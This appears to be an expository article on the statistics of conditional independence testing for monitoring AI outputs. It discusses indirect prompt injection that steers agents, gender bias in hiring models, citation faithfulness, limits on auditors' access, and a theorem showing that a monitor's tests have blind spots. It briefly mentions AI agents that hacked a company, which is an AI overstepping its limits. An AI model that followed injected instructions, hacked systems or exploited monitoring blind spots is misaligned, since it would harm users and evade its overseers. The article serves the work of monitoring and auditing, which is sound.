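# Limits on verifying what a model's output depends on through conditional independence testing

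## The monitor's question and the statistics it needs

Conditional independence testing examines whether two quantities still carry information about each other once we know a third. Statisticians use it to choose variables for a model, work out cause and effect from observational data, and check decisions for discrimination. A newer use is monitoring AI systems. A language model produces its output from a long text, which may contain a user's request, instructions from the company that runs the service, and documents from the web. The people responsible for the system may need to know whether a particular piece of that text affected the output. For example, they may need to know whether an instruction hidden in a web page steered an agent's action, whether an applicant's gender affected the rating a model gave, or whether an answer relied on the document it cites.

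AI agents, language models that browse and act on a user's behalf, read pages that anyone can write. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when this outside text carries instructions that the model may follow. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-facing machines, and confirmed 15,387 such instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as comments and metadata. Some told the model to send the user to a different website. Suppose an agent reads a page like that and then recommends the website. It may have followed the instruction, or the site may have been the best match for the request. There is no clean way to tell from the agent's input which happened, because the request and the page reach the model as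 one run of text.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five language models for hiring discrimination. They completed each of 2,484 anonymised résumés in twelve versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. For every version, the models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale. To signal gender, the study changed several cues together: name and honorific, pronouns, and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of the Japanese job market, varied only the name. "The effect of gender" therefore means different things in the two studies, and a monitor has to settle which input it is testing before it runs any statistics.

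Citations raise the same problem in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for the model to read and the model cites them in its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the document to make it. A model can write a date it learned in training and then cite a passage that agrees with it. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and a reader can't detect this by checking the passage. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests for this by replacing the date in the passages with a false one and asking again. The model took the date from the passages if its answer changes to the false one, and from training if its answer keeps the original.

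These questions have the same form. Let A be the input in question (the hidden instruction, the cues to gender, the cited document), Y the model's output, and Z everything the monitor takes as given, usually the rest of the input. The question is whether Y depends on A once Z is fixed.

### Independence given the rest of the input

A and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for every value z that can occur and for all a and y,

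p(a, y | z) = p(a | z) p(y | z).

The left side is the probability of seeing the input a together with the output y among cases where the rest of the input is z. The right side is what that probability would be if input and output were unrelated among those cases. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) starts from this definition. Dividing both sides by p(a | z) gives the equivalent form p(y | a, z) = p(y | z), which is closer to the monitor's concern. It means that learning A does not help someone predict the output if they already know the rest of the input.

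Two variables can be dependent overall but independent given Z. *Why testing conditional independence is so hard?* uses the example of lending, where race and loan decisions may be associated in the population at large, but race should not help predict the decision among applicants of equal creditworthiness. The same thing happens in the following invented set of 200 résumés, where A is the applicant's gender, Y is whether a model recommends an interview, and Z is whether the résumé lists management experience.

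| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Management experience | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| No management experience | 5 of 20 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All résumés | 65 of 100 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Overall, the model recommends men nearly twice as often as women. Within each row for Z, it recommends men and women at the same rate, and the definition holds exactly. Among the 100 résumés with management experience, 60 are both male and recommended, and that share of 0.60 equals the share of men (0.80) times the share recommended (0.75). The overall gap comes entirely from the larger number of men with management experience. The model could still be unfair, since an employer might have no good reason to reward management experience.

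Averages can also hide a dependence. Suppose managers and non-managers were equally numerous and each group were half men and half women. If a model favoured men among managers and women among non-managers by the same margin, the overall rates for men and women would match, and the dependence would show up only after splitting by Z.

### What a test promises

A monitor observes a limited number of cases, not these probabilities, so even when A and Y are independent given Z, the counts will seldom match as exactly as they do in the table. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when the mismatch is too large to attribute to chance. The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, here that A and Y are independent given Z. It includes every distribution that satisfies the equation above, which is a vast collection because Z can have any relation to A and Y.

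A false alarm is a rejection when the null hypothesis is true. The level of a test, often 5%, is the highest false-alarm rate it allows, and a test is valid if its false-alarm rate stays at or below the level for every distribution in the null hypothesis. For some tests, the false-alarm rate only approaches the level as data accumulate, and the amount of data needed depends on the distribution. At any given sample size, false alarms may therefore still be far too common for some distribution. Shah and Peters call this weaker guarantee pointwise asymptotic level. They would want at least uniform asymptotic level, in which a single sample size brings the rate close to the level for all distributions.

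Power is the probability that the test rejects when the null hypothesis is false. It depends on how strong the dependence is, what shape it takes and how many cases the monitor has. Validity without power is worthless: a rule that ignores the data and raises the alarm at random one time in twenty is a perfectly valid test at the 5% level, and its power is 5% against everything. (When Z varies continuously, Shah and Peters proved, no valid test does better than that.)

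Most tests report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the level. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the output is independent of the input. A single low p-value is also weak evidence in a large sweep, since a monitor who runs a valid 5% test on 1,000 harmless prompts may get around 50 alarms.

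*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that once the regulator and the company have agreed on the hypothesis and the tolerable error rates, working out how much evidence and access the auditor needs is a statistical problem.

### The permutation test

For plain independence, with no Z, there is a test that is valid under almost no assumptions. Take ten invented ratings out of 100.

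| | Men's ratings | Women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Management experience | 84, 83, 82, 80 | 81 |
| No management experience | 62 | 64, 63, 61, 60 |

If we ignore the rows for now, the men average 78.2 and the women 65.8, a gap of 12.4 points. To judge whether that is large, we can keep the ten ratings fixed and shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" among them. Of the 252 ways to assign five labels of each kind, 11, including the actual one, produce a gap of at least 12.4 points in the men's favour. The p-value is 11/252, or 0.044, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

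This works because, if gender and rating are independent, each of the 252 arrangements of the labels was equally likely. The real arrangement is therefore a random draw from the list, and it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the most extreme 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the full proof, which requires the records to be independent draws from one source but assumes nothing about how the ratings are distributed. The result holds for any number of records and any statistic. The monitor could replace the difference in averages with the output of a neural network and the test would keep its level, though a badly chosen statistic would reduce its power.

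With more than a few records, there are too many arrangements to list, so the monitor draws M random shuffles, counts those whose statistic equals or exceeds the real one, and computes the p-value as (1 + count)/(1 + M). The added ones count the real arrangement. Without them, the p-value could be zero and the guarantee would fail.

The rejection above is correct, since gender and rating are associated in these data. But the monitor's question was about gender given experience, and testing that requires shuffling only within rows. One of the five ratings in the top row belongs to a woman and one of the five in the bottom row to a man, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 possible arrangements. Ten of them give a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is therefore 0.40, which is not evidence that rating depends on gender given experience.

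As before, shuffling within groups keeps the test's level because, under the null hypothesis, A and Y are independent among records that share a value of Z, so every arrangement within the group is equally likely. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, describe this guarantee as universal when Z is discrete, meaning that it holds for any test statistic. But the test is useful only if values of Z repeat. If every record has its own value of Z, the only permitted arrangement is the observed one, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never rejects. Management experience repeats often because it takes only two values, but Z in most monitoring problems is the full text of a prompt, which hardly ever occurs twice.

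### Recorded data, re-runs and model internals

A monitor's options here depend on its access. The least demanding kind is access to logs of inputs and outputs that the monitor did not choose. Logs contain only the combinations of A and Z that happened to occur. If the same question always came with the same document, then A (the document) never varies once Z (the question) is fixed, and the monitor cannot tell from any number of logs whether the document affected the output. Logs may also omit part of Z. For example, one employer might attract mostly women and give the model stricter instructions. If the log omits those instructions, ratings will appear to depend on gender even though the difference comes from the instructions.

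A re-run puts the same Z through the model again with A changed, removed or redrawn. Keita and colleagues did this with résumés and Abbas and colleagues with dates. The monitor decides how A varies and can repeat Z as many times as the budget allows.

White-box access also lets the monitor read and change the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a scale of access that starts with the output alone, adds the scores or probabilities behind it, and then adds access to the hidden layers one at a time, from last to first.

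Which kind a monitor gets depends largely on its institutional position. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows an invented case in which an AI financial adviser begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that deploys the adviser holds the logs, prompts and document store, and can replay the parts it controls. The company that built the model can inspect its weights and training data. An outside regulator sees inputs and outputs. Even a regulator who can query the system may not be querying the version that caused the harm, because providers update their models without notice.

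Real investigators have had less than that. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved, so they could not re-run it.

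Re-running a model on the same input can produce a different output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw, controlled by a setting called temperature (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token, but identical requests can still produce different outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) attributes much of this to servers that process requests in batches of varying size. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks.

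Y is random even when A and Z are both fixed, so p(y | a, z) is a distribution over possible outputs. If a model estimates $80,000 for Emily and $82,000 for Ryan, the monitor learns little from the difference without knowing how much estimates for Emily vary between runs. Keita and colleagues included a baseline of repeated identical prompts for this reason. Matching outputs are just as hard to interpret, because a hidden instruction that succeeds in one run out of twenty will fail in all five re-runs 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power).

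### Finding dependence and certifying independence

Suppose a monitor runs an agent five times with the hidden instruction and five times without it, and the agent behaves normally in all ten runs. Every shuffle of the labels gives the same statistic, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible value. This doesn't show that the agent's behaviour is independent of the instruction, because an instruction that works one time in twenty, on an agent that otherwise behaves normally, would produce the same result 77% of the time.

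When a valid test at the 5% level rejects, the level supports the claim that there is dependence, because the test would raise an alarm at most 5% of the time if there were none. When the test does not reject, the level does not support a claim of independence, because it limits false alarms but not missed dependence. The chance of missing a dependence is determined by the test's power, which varies with the unknown strength of that dependence. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in how data depend on one another, says that a non-rejection "carries no positive content" for a related null hypothesis, exchangeability, under which the order of the records carries no information. A certificate needs either a proof that the dependence is absent or a stated error rate for the claim that it is smaller than some stated size.

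## Three meanings of "the output depends on the input"

Conditional independence is a property of a joint distribution, which describes how often each input occurs with each output. People who ask whether an output depended on an input often mean something else. They may be asking whether the model uses the input at all, or whether this particular output would have been different without it.

To compare these questions, we can write the output as Y = f(A, Z, U), where f represents the model's weights and the software that runs them, and U represents the random numbers the software draws when it picks tokens. Let Q(a, z) be the distribution of outputs for a given a and z.

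Conditional dependence means that A and Y are not conditionally independent given Z. Whether it holds depends on both the model and the values of A and Z that people submit.

Functional dependence is a property of the model alone. The output depends functionally on A at z if two values a and a′ give different output distributions, Q(a, z) ≠ Q(a′, z), whether or not anyone has ever submitted those inputs. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines an input as globally irrelevant in this sense if changing it never changes the function's output. That standard is too strict for a language model, since an applicant's name matters when the prompt asks for it. A useful claim of functional independence therefore has to state which values of Z it covers.

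Counterfactual dependence concerns a single run. Suppose the input A was a, the rest of the input was z, and the software drew the random numbers u. The output depended counterfactually on A if changing a to a′, while keeping z and u fixed, would have changed the output: f(a′, z, u) ≠ f(a, z, u).

### Why output distributions do not settle a single case

Suppose an agent recommends a certain website in 70% of runs when a page contains a hidden instruction and in 40% of runs when it does not. The recommendation depends functionally on the instruction. But if the agent recommended the site in a particular run with the instruction, these rates don't establish whether it would have done so without the instruction.

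The two percentages aren't enough to answer this. The software might draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and recommend the site if u is below 0.7 with the instruction, or below 0.4 without it. Then 4/7 (57%) of the recommendations that followed the instruction would have happened anyway. A second program might behave the same way with the instruction but, without it, recommend the site if u is above 0.6. It would also recommend the site 40% of the time without the instruction, but only values of u between 0.6 and 0.7 would lead to a recommendation in both cases, so the share would fall to 1/7 (14%). Nobody could tell the two programs apart by re-running them with fresh random numbers, no matter how many times.

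Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two causal models can agree on the results of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Answering a counterfactual question about a model's output therefore requires knowing or assuming how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build a sampler for which the answer is well defined. For each possible next token, it adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. To find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, Chatzi and colleagues change the prompt and reuse the random numbers.

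If a change raises a chosen token's odds against every alternative, this sampler still chooses that token. In the website example, the answer with this sampler is 57%. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, while Ravfogel and colleagues infer plausible random numbers from a finished output, which is the only option if nobody saved the originals. Either way, the result applies to the incident only if the deployed system used the same kind of sampler.

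### The link between the logs and the function

Logs can reveal functional dependence under one condition: U must be independent of (A, Z). This is reasonable if A and Z together make up the whole input, the model is fixed, and the software draws fresh random numbers for every request. The following then holds:

A and Y are conditionally independent given Z if and only if, for almost every z, Q(a, z) is the same for almost all values a that occur with that z.

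"Almost" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. If A and Z take only finitely many values, the statement applies to every z that can occur and every a that can occur with it.

The proof starts from the fact that learning A = a and Z = z does not change the distribution of U, so the distribution of Y given a and z is Q(a, z). If A and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then p(y | a, z) = p(y | z) for almost all a that occur with z. Since p(y | z) does not involve a, Q(a, z) is the same for all of these values. Conversely, suppose Q(a, z) equals a single distribution R(z) for almost all a that occur with z. Then p(y | z) is also R(z), because it is the average of p(y | a, z) over those values. So p(y | a, z) = p(y | z), which is conditional independence.

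Under this condition, conditional dependence implies functional dependence. Functional dependence does not imply conditional dependence, because conditional dependence involves only the values of A that occur with a given z. For example, a model may respond strongly to an instruction that no page has yet contained, but the joint distribution of the logs will be the same as if it did not.

The statement also concerns whole distributions of outputs, so comparing averages is not enough. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that averages suffice when the output is a function of the inputs plus noise unrelated to them. It also gives a counterexample where that assumption fails: one input sets the average of the output and another sets only its spread. Similarly, if a model's salary estimates averaged $80,000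 for both men and women but scattered twice as widely for women, a monitor who compared only the averages would find no difference.

### Inputs that do not vary once Z is known

In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, two inputs are always equal and the function returns their average. Each input determines the other, so each is conditionally independent of the output given the other. The function still uses both, since changing the inputs from (0, 0) to (2, 0) would change the output from 0 to 1, but (2, 0) never occurs in the data. Similarly, if a résumé indicates gender through both an honorific (A) and pronouns (included in Z), a model could base its whole decision on the honorific and the null hypothesis of conditional independence would still be true.

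Text makes this problem hard to avoid. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly people reply. Z could be the whole email, because its topic or style might affect both politeness and reply time. But the text also determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch instead replace the text with two predictions made from it, the reply time if the email is polite and the reply time if it is rude. Emails with the same two predictions may differ in politeness, so they can be compared. The replacement makes Z coarser and requires several assumptions about how the text affects the reply.

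Deleting names and pronouns from Z may not help much. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models inferred gender from anonymised résumés with F1 scores between 0.911 and 0.980, relying mainly on leisure and extracurricular activities. (F1 combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right, and its maximum is 1.) When the researchers left out all such markers, the score fell to 0.472. If Z nearly determines gender, very few records share the same z but differ in gender, so a test has little data to use.

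An input that is constant across the logs is an extreme case. If a web page contained the same hidden instruction for the whole period the logs cover, A has only one value, and the null hypothesis is true even if the instruction determined every answer. The same applies to an operator's standing instructions. The null hypothesis is also true if A varies across the logs but never varies for a given z, as when each question always comes with the same document.

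### What Z leaves out, and what it should not contain

Conditional dependence can also appear when the model does not use A. Suppose a model never sees an applicant's gender, and recommends 80% of applicants who list rugby as a hobby and 40% of the rest. Among applicants with the same experience, 70% of the men and 10% of the women list rugby. If Z contains only experience, the model recommends 68% of men (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 44% of women (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) at the same value of Z. Rugby is a proxy for gender, meaning a variable that carries information about it. Because Z omits the hobby, the hobby becomes part of the "noise" U. U is then related to gender, which violates the condition for inferring functional dependence from the logs.

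Proxies can be hard to spot. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Gender remained easy to recover after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, because a small set of seemingly neutral word choices still differed between men's and women's résumés.

Adding the hobby to Z removes the dependence but doesn't make the model fair. If a model selects for rugby, a monitor who conditions on the full résumé would find no dependence on gender, while one who conditions on experience alone would find a large dependence. Both would be right, and choosing what to condition on means deciding which differences between applicants are a legitimate basis for the decision.

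The same disagreement has arisen over methods for explaining model outputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over whether an input that a function does not use should receive credit when it is a proxy for one the function does use. Some researchers want this indirect influence to count, while others consider counting it paradoxical. Both choices have practical drawbacks. Crediting proxies requires modeling how the inputs relate to each other. The alternative, changing one input while holding the others fixed, may give the function combinations of inputs that never occur in practice.

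Z can also include too many variables. Suppose a hidden instruction leads an agent to write a plan, and the agent then acts on the plan alone. If Z includes the plan, the action is conditionally independent of the instruction, although the instruction caused it. Raskutti and colleagues describe the general case, in which conditioning on an intermediate step hides a causal effect. To assess the total effect of A, a monitor should leave out of Z anything that A could have changed.

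### Memorisation as a source of dependence

Sometimes A is not in the input. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that summarise political speeches, where Z is the speech, Y is the summary and A is the speaker's gender or party. It defines bias as information about the speaker that is in the summary but not in the speech.

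The task prompt is the same for every speech, so such information could reach the summary only through the training data (via the model's weights) or the sampling noise. If the training data are independent of the test records, neither source carries any information about the speaker, and the null hypothesis is true. This holds even for an unfair model, such as one that guesses gender from a speech's topics and writes harsher summaries for apparent women, because its summaries would contain no information about gender beyond what is in the speech.

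A true dependence must therefore arise through the model, and Simnacher and colleagues consider memorisation a plausible explanation. If the training data included the speech, or other speeches by the same person, the model may reproduce phrasing or framing tied to the speaker. They report evidence of dependence in summaries of German parliamentary speeches, but note that rejecting the null hypothesis does not show that memorisation is the cause.

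A much simpler model illustrates the mechanism. Each record has a Z made of ten random numbers and an A equal to the first of them plus random noise. The model predicts A for a given Z by averaging the A values of the k training records with the most similar Z. This prediction is the output Y.

When the test records are new, the prediction is an average of other records' values, so it contains nothing about the record's own noise. A regression-based test at the 5% level rejected about 5% of the time, as it should. When the test records come from the training data, each record is its own nearest neighbour, so its own A makes up 1/k of the prediction. With k = 2, a record whose A is 3 and whose other neighbour has an A of 1 gets a prediction of 2. If its A were 5, the prediction would be 3. Simnacher and colleagues tried k = 2, 5 and 10, and the test rejected more often when k was smaller,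 because each record then had more weight in its own prediction.

A is not an input to this model, so it cannot be changed in a re-run. Once training is over, the prediction is a function of Z alone, and someone who could run the model would learn nothing more about its output from A. The dependence exists only if the trained model is not taken as given. Like the hobby in the rugby example, the training data are related to A and affect the output, but are not included in Z.

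### Which meaning each question needs

Writing on discrimination law commonly separates direct discrimination, such as rejecting a qualified borrower because of their demographic group, from indirect discrimination, such as refusing service to certain postcodes. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) treats them as different causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision. Direct use of the attribute is functional dependence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests for it with pairs of candidate profiles that match in education and employment history but have different names, including 48,048 pairs that contrast a man with a woman. This design can show that a model responds to the name, but not whether it disadvantages women through their hobbies or career breaks, because those are the same in both profiles.

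To check for proxy discrimination, a monitor can test for conditional dependence on gender with Z limited to legitimate reasons for the decision, or it can let A be the proxy itself. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) takes the second approach and defines proxy discrimination by the effect of changing the proxy. Deleting rugby from a résumé is easier to define than changing the applicant's gender, which may have shaped everything else on the résumé.

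*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) lists equalised odds, another conditional independence criterion, among the main uses of such tests. Equalised odds requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome, so Z is whether the applicant would do well in the job rather than the rest of the résumé. This requirement can conflict with a ban on using the attribute directly. If all the applicants in the rugby example would do well, the gap between 68% and 44% violates equalised odds even though the model never sees gender. One way to remove this conditional dependence is to show the model each applicant's gender and have it recommend more women, but its output would then functionally depend on gender.

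A monitor investigating an incident needs to know whether a hidden instruction caused a particular recommendation, which is a counterfactual question. If the monitor is instead assessing an agent, it needs to know whether instructions on web pages can steer the agent. That question is functional, and the answer has to cover instructions that appear in no log, because an attacker can always write a new one.

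Citation faithfulness is also a counterfactual question, because it concerns what the model relied on for one answer. Abbas and colleagues replaced the date in a passage and asked again, which measures functional dependence. Functional and counterfactual dependence nearly coincide if the model gives the original date in almost every run with the original passage and the false date in almost every run with the altered one, because almost any random numbers would then produce the switch. If only 60% of runs switch, the experiment doesn't show whether the answer under investigation would have switched.

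Whether the output depends on the input also varies with the alternative input used for comparison. A model that learned the date in training may copy a false date from an altered passage, yet give the correct date when there is no passage. Its answer depends on the passage when the original is compared with the altered version, but not when it is compared with no passage.

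## Why no test of conditional independence works for every distribution

The permutation test keeps its level for any distribution when there is no Z, and shuffling within groups keeps it when values of Z repeat. If Z varies continuously, as a physical measurement does and an embedding (a vector of numbers that represents a text) very nearly does, no value occurs twice and there is nothing to shuffle. Shah and Peters proved that no other method can fill this gap. Their theorem concerns distributions with a density, which means that any set of outcomes with zero volume has zero probability:

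Suppose Z is continuous and the joint distribution of (A, Y, Z) has a density. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every such distribution under which A and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then its power is at most α against every such distribution under which they are conditionally dependent given Z.

The theorem holds at every sample size, so collecting more records does not help, and it covers randomized tests. It also holds when A, Y and Z are restricted to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so extreme values are not the cause. A valid 5% test therefore does no better than rejecting conditional independence at random 5% of the time.

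The theorem requires only Z to be continuous. Shah and Peters note that A and Y can be discrete, so it applies when A records whether a hidden instruction was present. Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for distributions that are not purely continuous.

### The thirtieth decimal place

An example from He et al. illustrates most of the idea. Z has a standard normal distribution, and D is its thirtieth decimal digit. A and Y each equal D plus their own independent standard normal noise. The digit has a variance of about 8.25 and the noise a variance of 1, so the correlation between A and Y is about 8.25/9.25, or 0.89. Anyone who plots the data will see a strong relation between A and Y, and no relation between either of them and Z. Yet A and Y are conditionally independent given Z, because Z determines D and the remaining noise in A is independent of the noise in Y.

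Suppose instead that D is a random digit unrelated to Z. Knowing Z then reveals nothing about D, so A and Y are strongly dependent given Z, and a useful test should reject. But we can turn any such record into one where D comes from Z by overwriting the thirtieth decimal of Z with D. This changes Z by less than 10⁻²⁹. Software usually stores a number to about 16 significant digits, so the two data files would almost certainly be identical, and any test would have to reject equally often in both cases. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time when D comes from Z therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting the dependence when D is unrelated to Z.

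A monitor who suspected this could store more digits and check the thirtieth, but the same construction would then work with a later digit. The theorem lets us pick the troublesome distribution after the monitor has chosen a test and a sample size. He and colleagues call that distribution the test's "blind spot" because it is conditionally independent, but the test treats it like the dependent one.

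### How the proof hides A inside Z

Suppose a test rejects with probability greater than α when the data come from Q, which can be any conditionally dependent distribution. Shah and Peters construct a conditionally independent distribution, P, under which the test also rejects with probability greater than α, so the test cannot have level α.

The datasets on which the test rejects form its rejection region. With n records of three numbers each, this region lies in a space of 3n dimensions. Assume for now that it consists of finitely many boxes. A dataset well inside a box stays inside if every number in it moves by less than some small ε, and datasets very close to an edge have little total probability. We therefore only need to find a P whose samples we can produce by moving every number in samples of Q by less than ε.

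The following table takes one invented record through the construction. It uses decimal digits, where Shah and Peters use binary ones.

| | A | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record from Q | 0.6318 | 0.2205 | 0.4179 |
| Cut off after two digits | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Digits of A appended to Z | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.4163 |
| Noise added after the last digit | 0.6357 | 0.2291 | 0.416382 |

Once the digits of A are in Z, Z determines the shortened A. Y then gives no further information about the shortened A, so the two are conditionally independent given Z. But all the values now lie on a grid, so their distribution has no density. The last step restores the density by adding independent random noise to each number. The noise in Z is small enough that the hidden digits can still be recovered.

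Conditional independence survives this step. Let g(z) be the value of A hidden in z, and let q be the density of the noise added to A. Since this noise has nothing to do with Y or Z,

p(a, y | z) = q(a − g(z)) p(y | z).

The first factor on the right is p(a | z), so this is the definition of conditional independence. No number in the example has changed by more than 0.01. If we kept twenty digits instead of two, every change would be below 10⁻²⁰, and by keeping enough digits we can make every change smaller than any given ε.

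A test's rejection region may be more intricate than a set of boxes, since the test could depend on distant digits. Finitely many boxes can still approximate the region, with a leftover of very small volume where the two disagree. But P puts all its probability on thin slices of space where the distant digits of Z match A. These slices might lie almost entirely in the leftover, and then the argument about boxes would not apply to the test.

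Shah and Peters solve this by scrambling the hidden digits in a huge number of ways. Each scrambling gives a candidate for P, and the slices of different candidates hardly overlap. A leftover with tiny volume cannot contain most of the slices of every candidate, so at least one candidate gives it little probability. Under that candidate, A and Y are conditionally independent and the test rejects more often than its level allows.

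### Far apart and still indistinguishable

Statisticians have known of untestable hypotheses since at least 1956, when Bahadur and Savage proved that a valid test of whether a distribution has mean zero has no power if the only assumption is that the variance is finite. To see why, suppose a quantity averages 1, and we replace it with −999,999 with probability one in a million. The average is now zero, but a sample of 1,000 records has only a 0.1% chance of containing the replacement.

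The two distributions in that example are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If two distributions are a distance d apart, a test's probability of rejecting on n records differs between them by at most n × d. In the problem of the mean, distributions that satisfy the null hypothesis lie arbitrarily close to every distribution that violates it, which is enough to make the hypothesis untestable.

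Conditional independence does not fit this pattern. For variables in any bounded range, Shah and Peters found a distribution whose total variation distance from every conditionally independent one is at least 1/24. The gap can be arbitrarily large in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly evidence accumulates for one known distribution against another. If A is standard normal, Y is A plus normal noise with variance σ², and Z is unrelated to both, the smallest divergence from any conditionally independent distribution is ½ log((1 + σ²)/σ²), which grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

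*Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows how distributions can be far apart and still impossible to tell apart by testing. In its construction, A, Y and Z all lie between 0 and 1. Under the dependent distribution, a coin toss puts A and Y either both in the lower half of the range or both in the upper half, and Z is unrelated to the toss. The independent distribution divides the range of Z into an even number of equal stripes. A and Y are drawn separately at random, from the lower half in odd-numbered stripes and from the upper half in even-numbered ones, so once Z is known, A carries no further information about Y.

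Under the striped distribution, A always lies in the half that goes with its stripe, while under the coin toss it does so half the time, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 1/2. Sutherland shows that the distance is exactly 1/2, however many stripes there are. A monitor who knew the number of stripes could tell the two distributions apart with a few records. But for any fixed test and sample size, the probability of rejection under the striped distribution approaches the probability under the coin toss as the stripes get finer.

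Trying every number of stripes would not help, because for any finite set of records from the coin toss, some number of stripes will almost surely fit them all perfectly by chance. The monitor would then explain the data by Z, although Z played no part in producing them. In Shah and Peters's geometric description, the dependent distribution can be well separated from each independent one, while mixtures of many independent ones come arbitrarily close to it.

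### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

The theorem assumes that a test keeps its level at every sample size, which most tests in practical use are not guaranteed to do. The two weaker guarantees, uniform and pointwise asymptotic level, have very different consequences. In the table, a "null distribution" is one under which A and Y are conditionally independent given Z.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What it allows when Z is continuous |
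|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample level | The false-alarm rate is at most α for every null distribution and sample size | Power of at most α against every dependent distribution |
| Uniform asymptotic level | The worst false-alarm rate over all null distributions is at most α in the limit | Limiting power of at most α against every dependent distribution |
| Pointwise asymptotic level | For each null distribution taken separately, the false-alarm rate is at most α in the limit | Limiting power above α against every dependent distribution, but by no minimum margin |

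If a test has only pointwise level, the null distribution with the highest false positive rate may change with the sample size, so there may be no sample size at which the test controls the false positive rate for every null distribution.

Shah and Peters prove in a corollary that the impossibility result still holds if we require only uniform asymptotic level. Sutherland notes that this requirement is hardly weaker than finite-sample level. If a test's worst false-alarm rate converges to α as the sample grows, we can randomly withdraw a small share of its rejections to get a test that has level α at every sample size and behaves almost identically on large samples.

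The impossibility also applies to a monitor that keeps collecting records from a continuous stream of logs until the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) reports that Waudby-Smith and colleagues have extended the result to tests that can stop at any time, even those that must wait for an arbitrarily large number of records before stopping.

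Pointwise level looked more promising because requiring only that makes it possible to test a mean. The ordinary t-test has pointwise asymptotic level for every distribution with finite variance, and its power approaches 1 whenever the mean is not zero. Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out only the uniform version of the guarantee. A conditional independence test with the t-test's properties would have been enough for many purposes, and two groups of researchers believed they had one.

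In 2012, Györfi and Walk proposed a conditional independence test and claimed that, for any distribution, it would make only finitely many mistakes on an endless stream of records. In 2021, Neykov and colleagues found an error in the proof and added that the claim seemed to contradict Shah and Peters's theorem. According to He and Sutherland, that remark is mistaken because Györfi and Walk claimed only a pointwise guarantee. Györfi, Linder and Walk repaired the proof in 2023 by assuming smoothness. Sutherland says the repair shows that the original argument, if sound, would have given a uniform guarantee, which cannot exist.

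Zhang and colleagues published the other claim in 2011, for a test based on kernels (functions that measure how similar two data points are). Their proof sketch applied a property of the true conditional averages of A and Y given Z to averages estimated from data. When Sutherland asked about this step, one of the authors acknowledged the gap and invited suggestions for closing it.

### What pointwise level can and cannot buy

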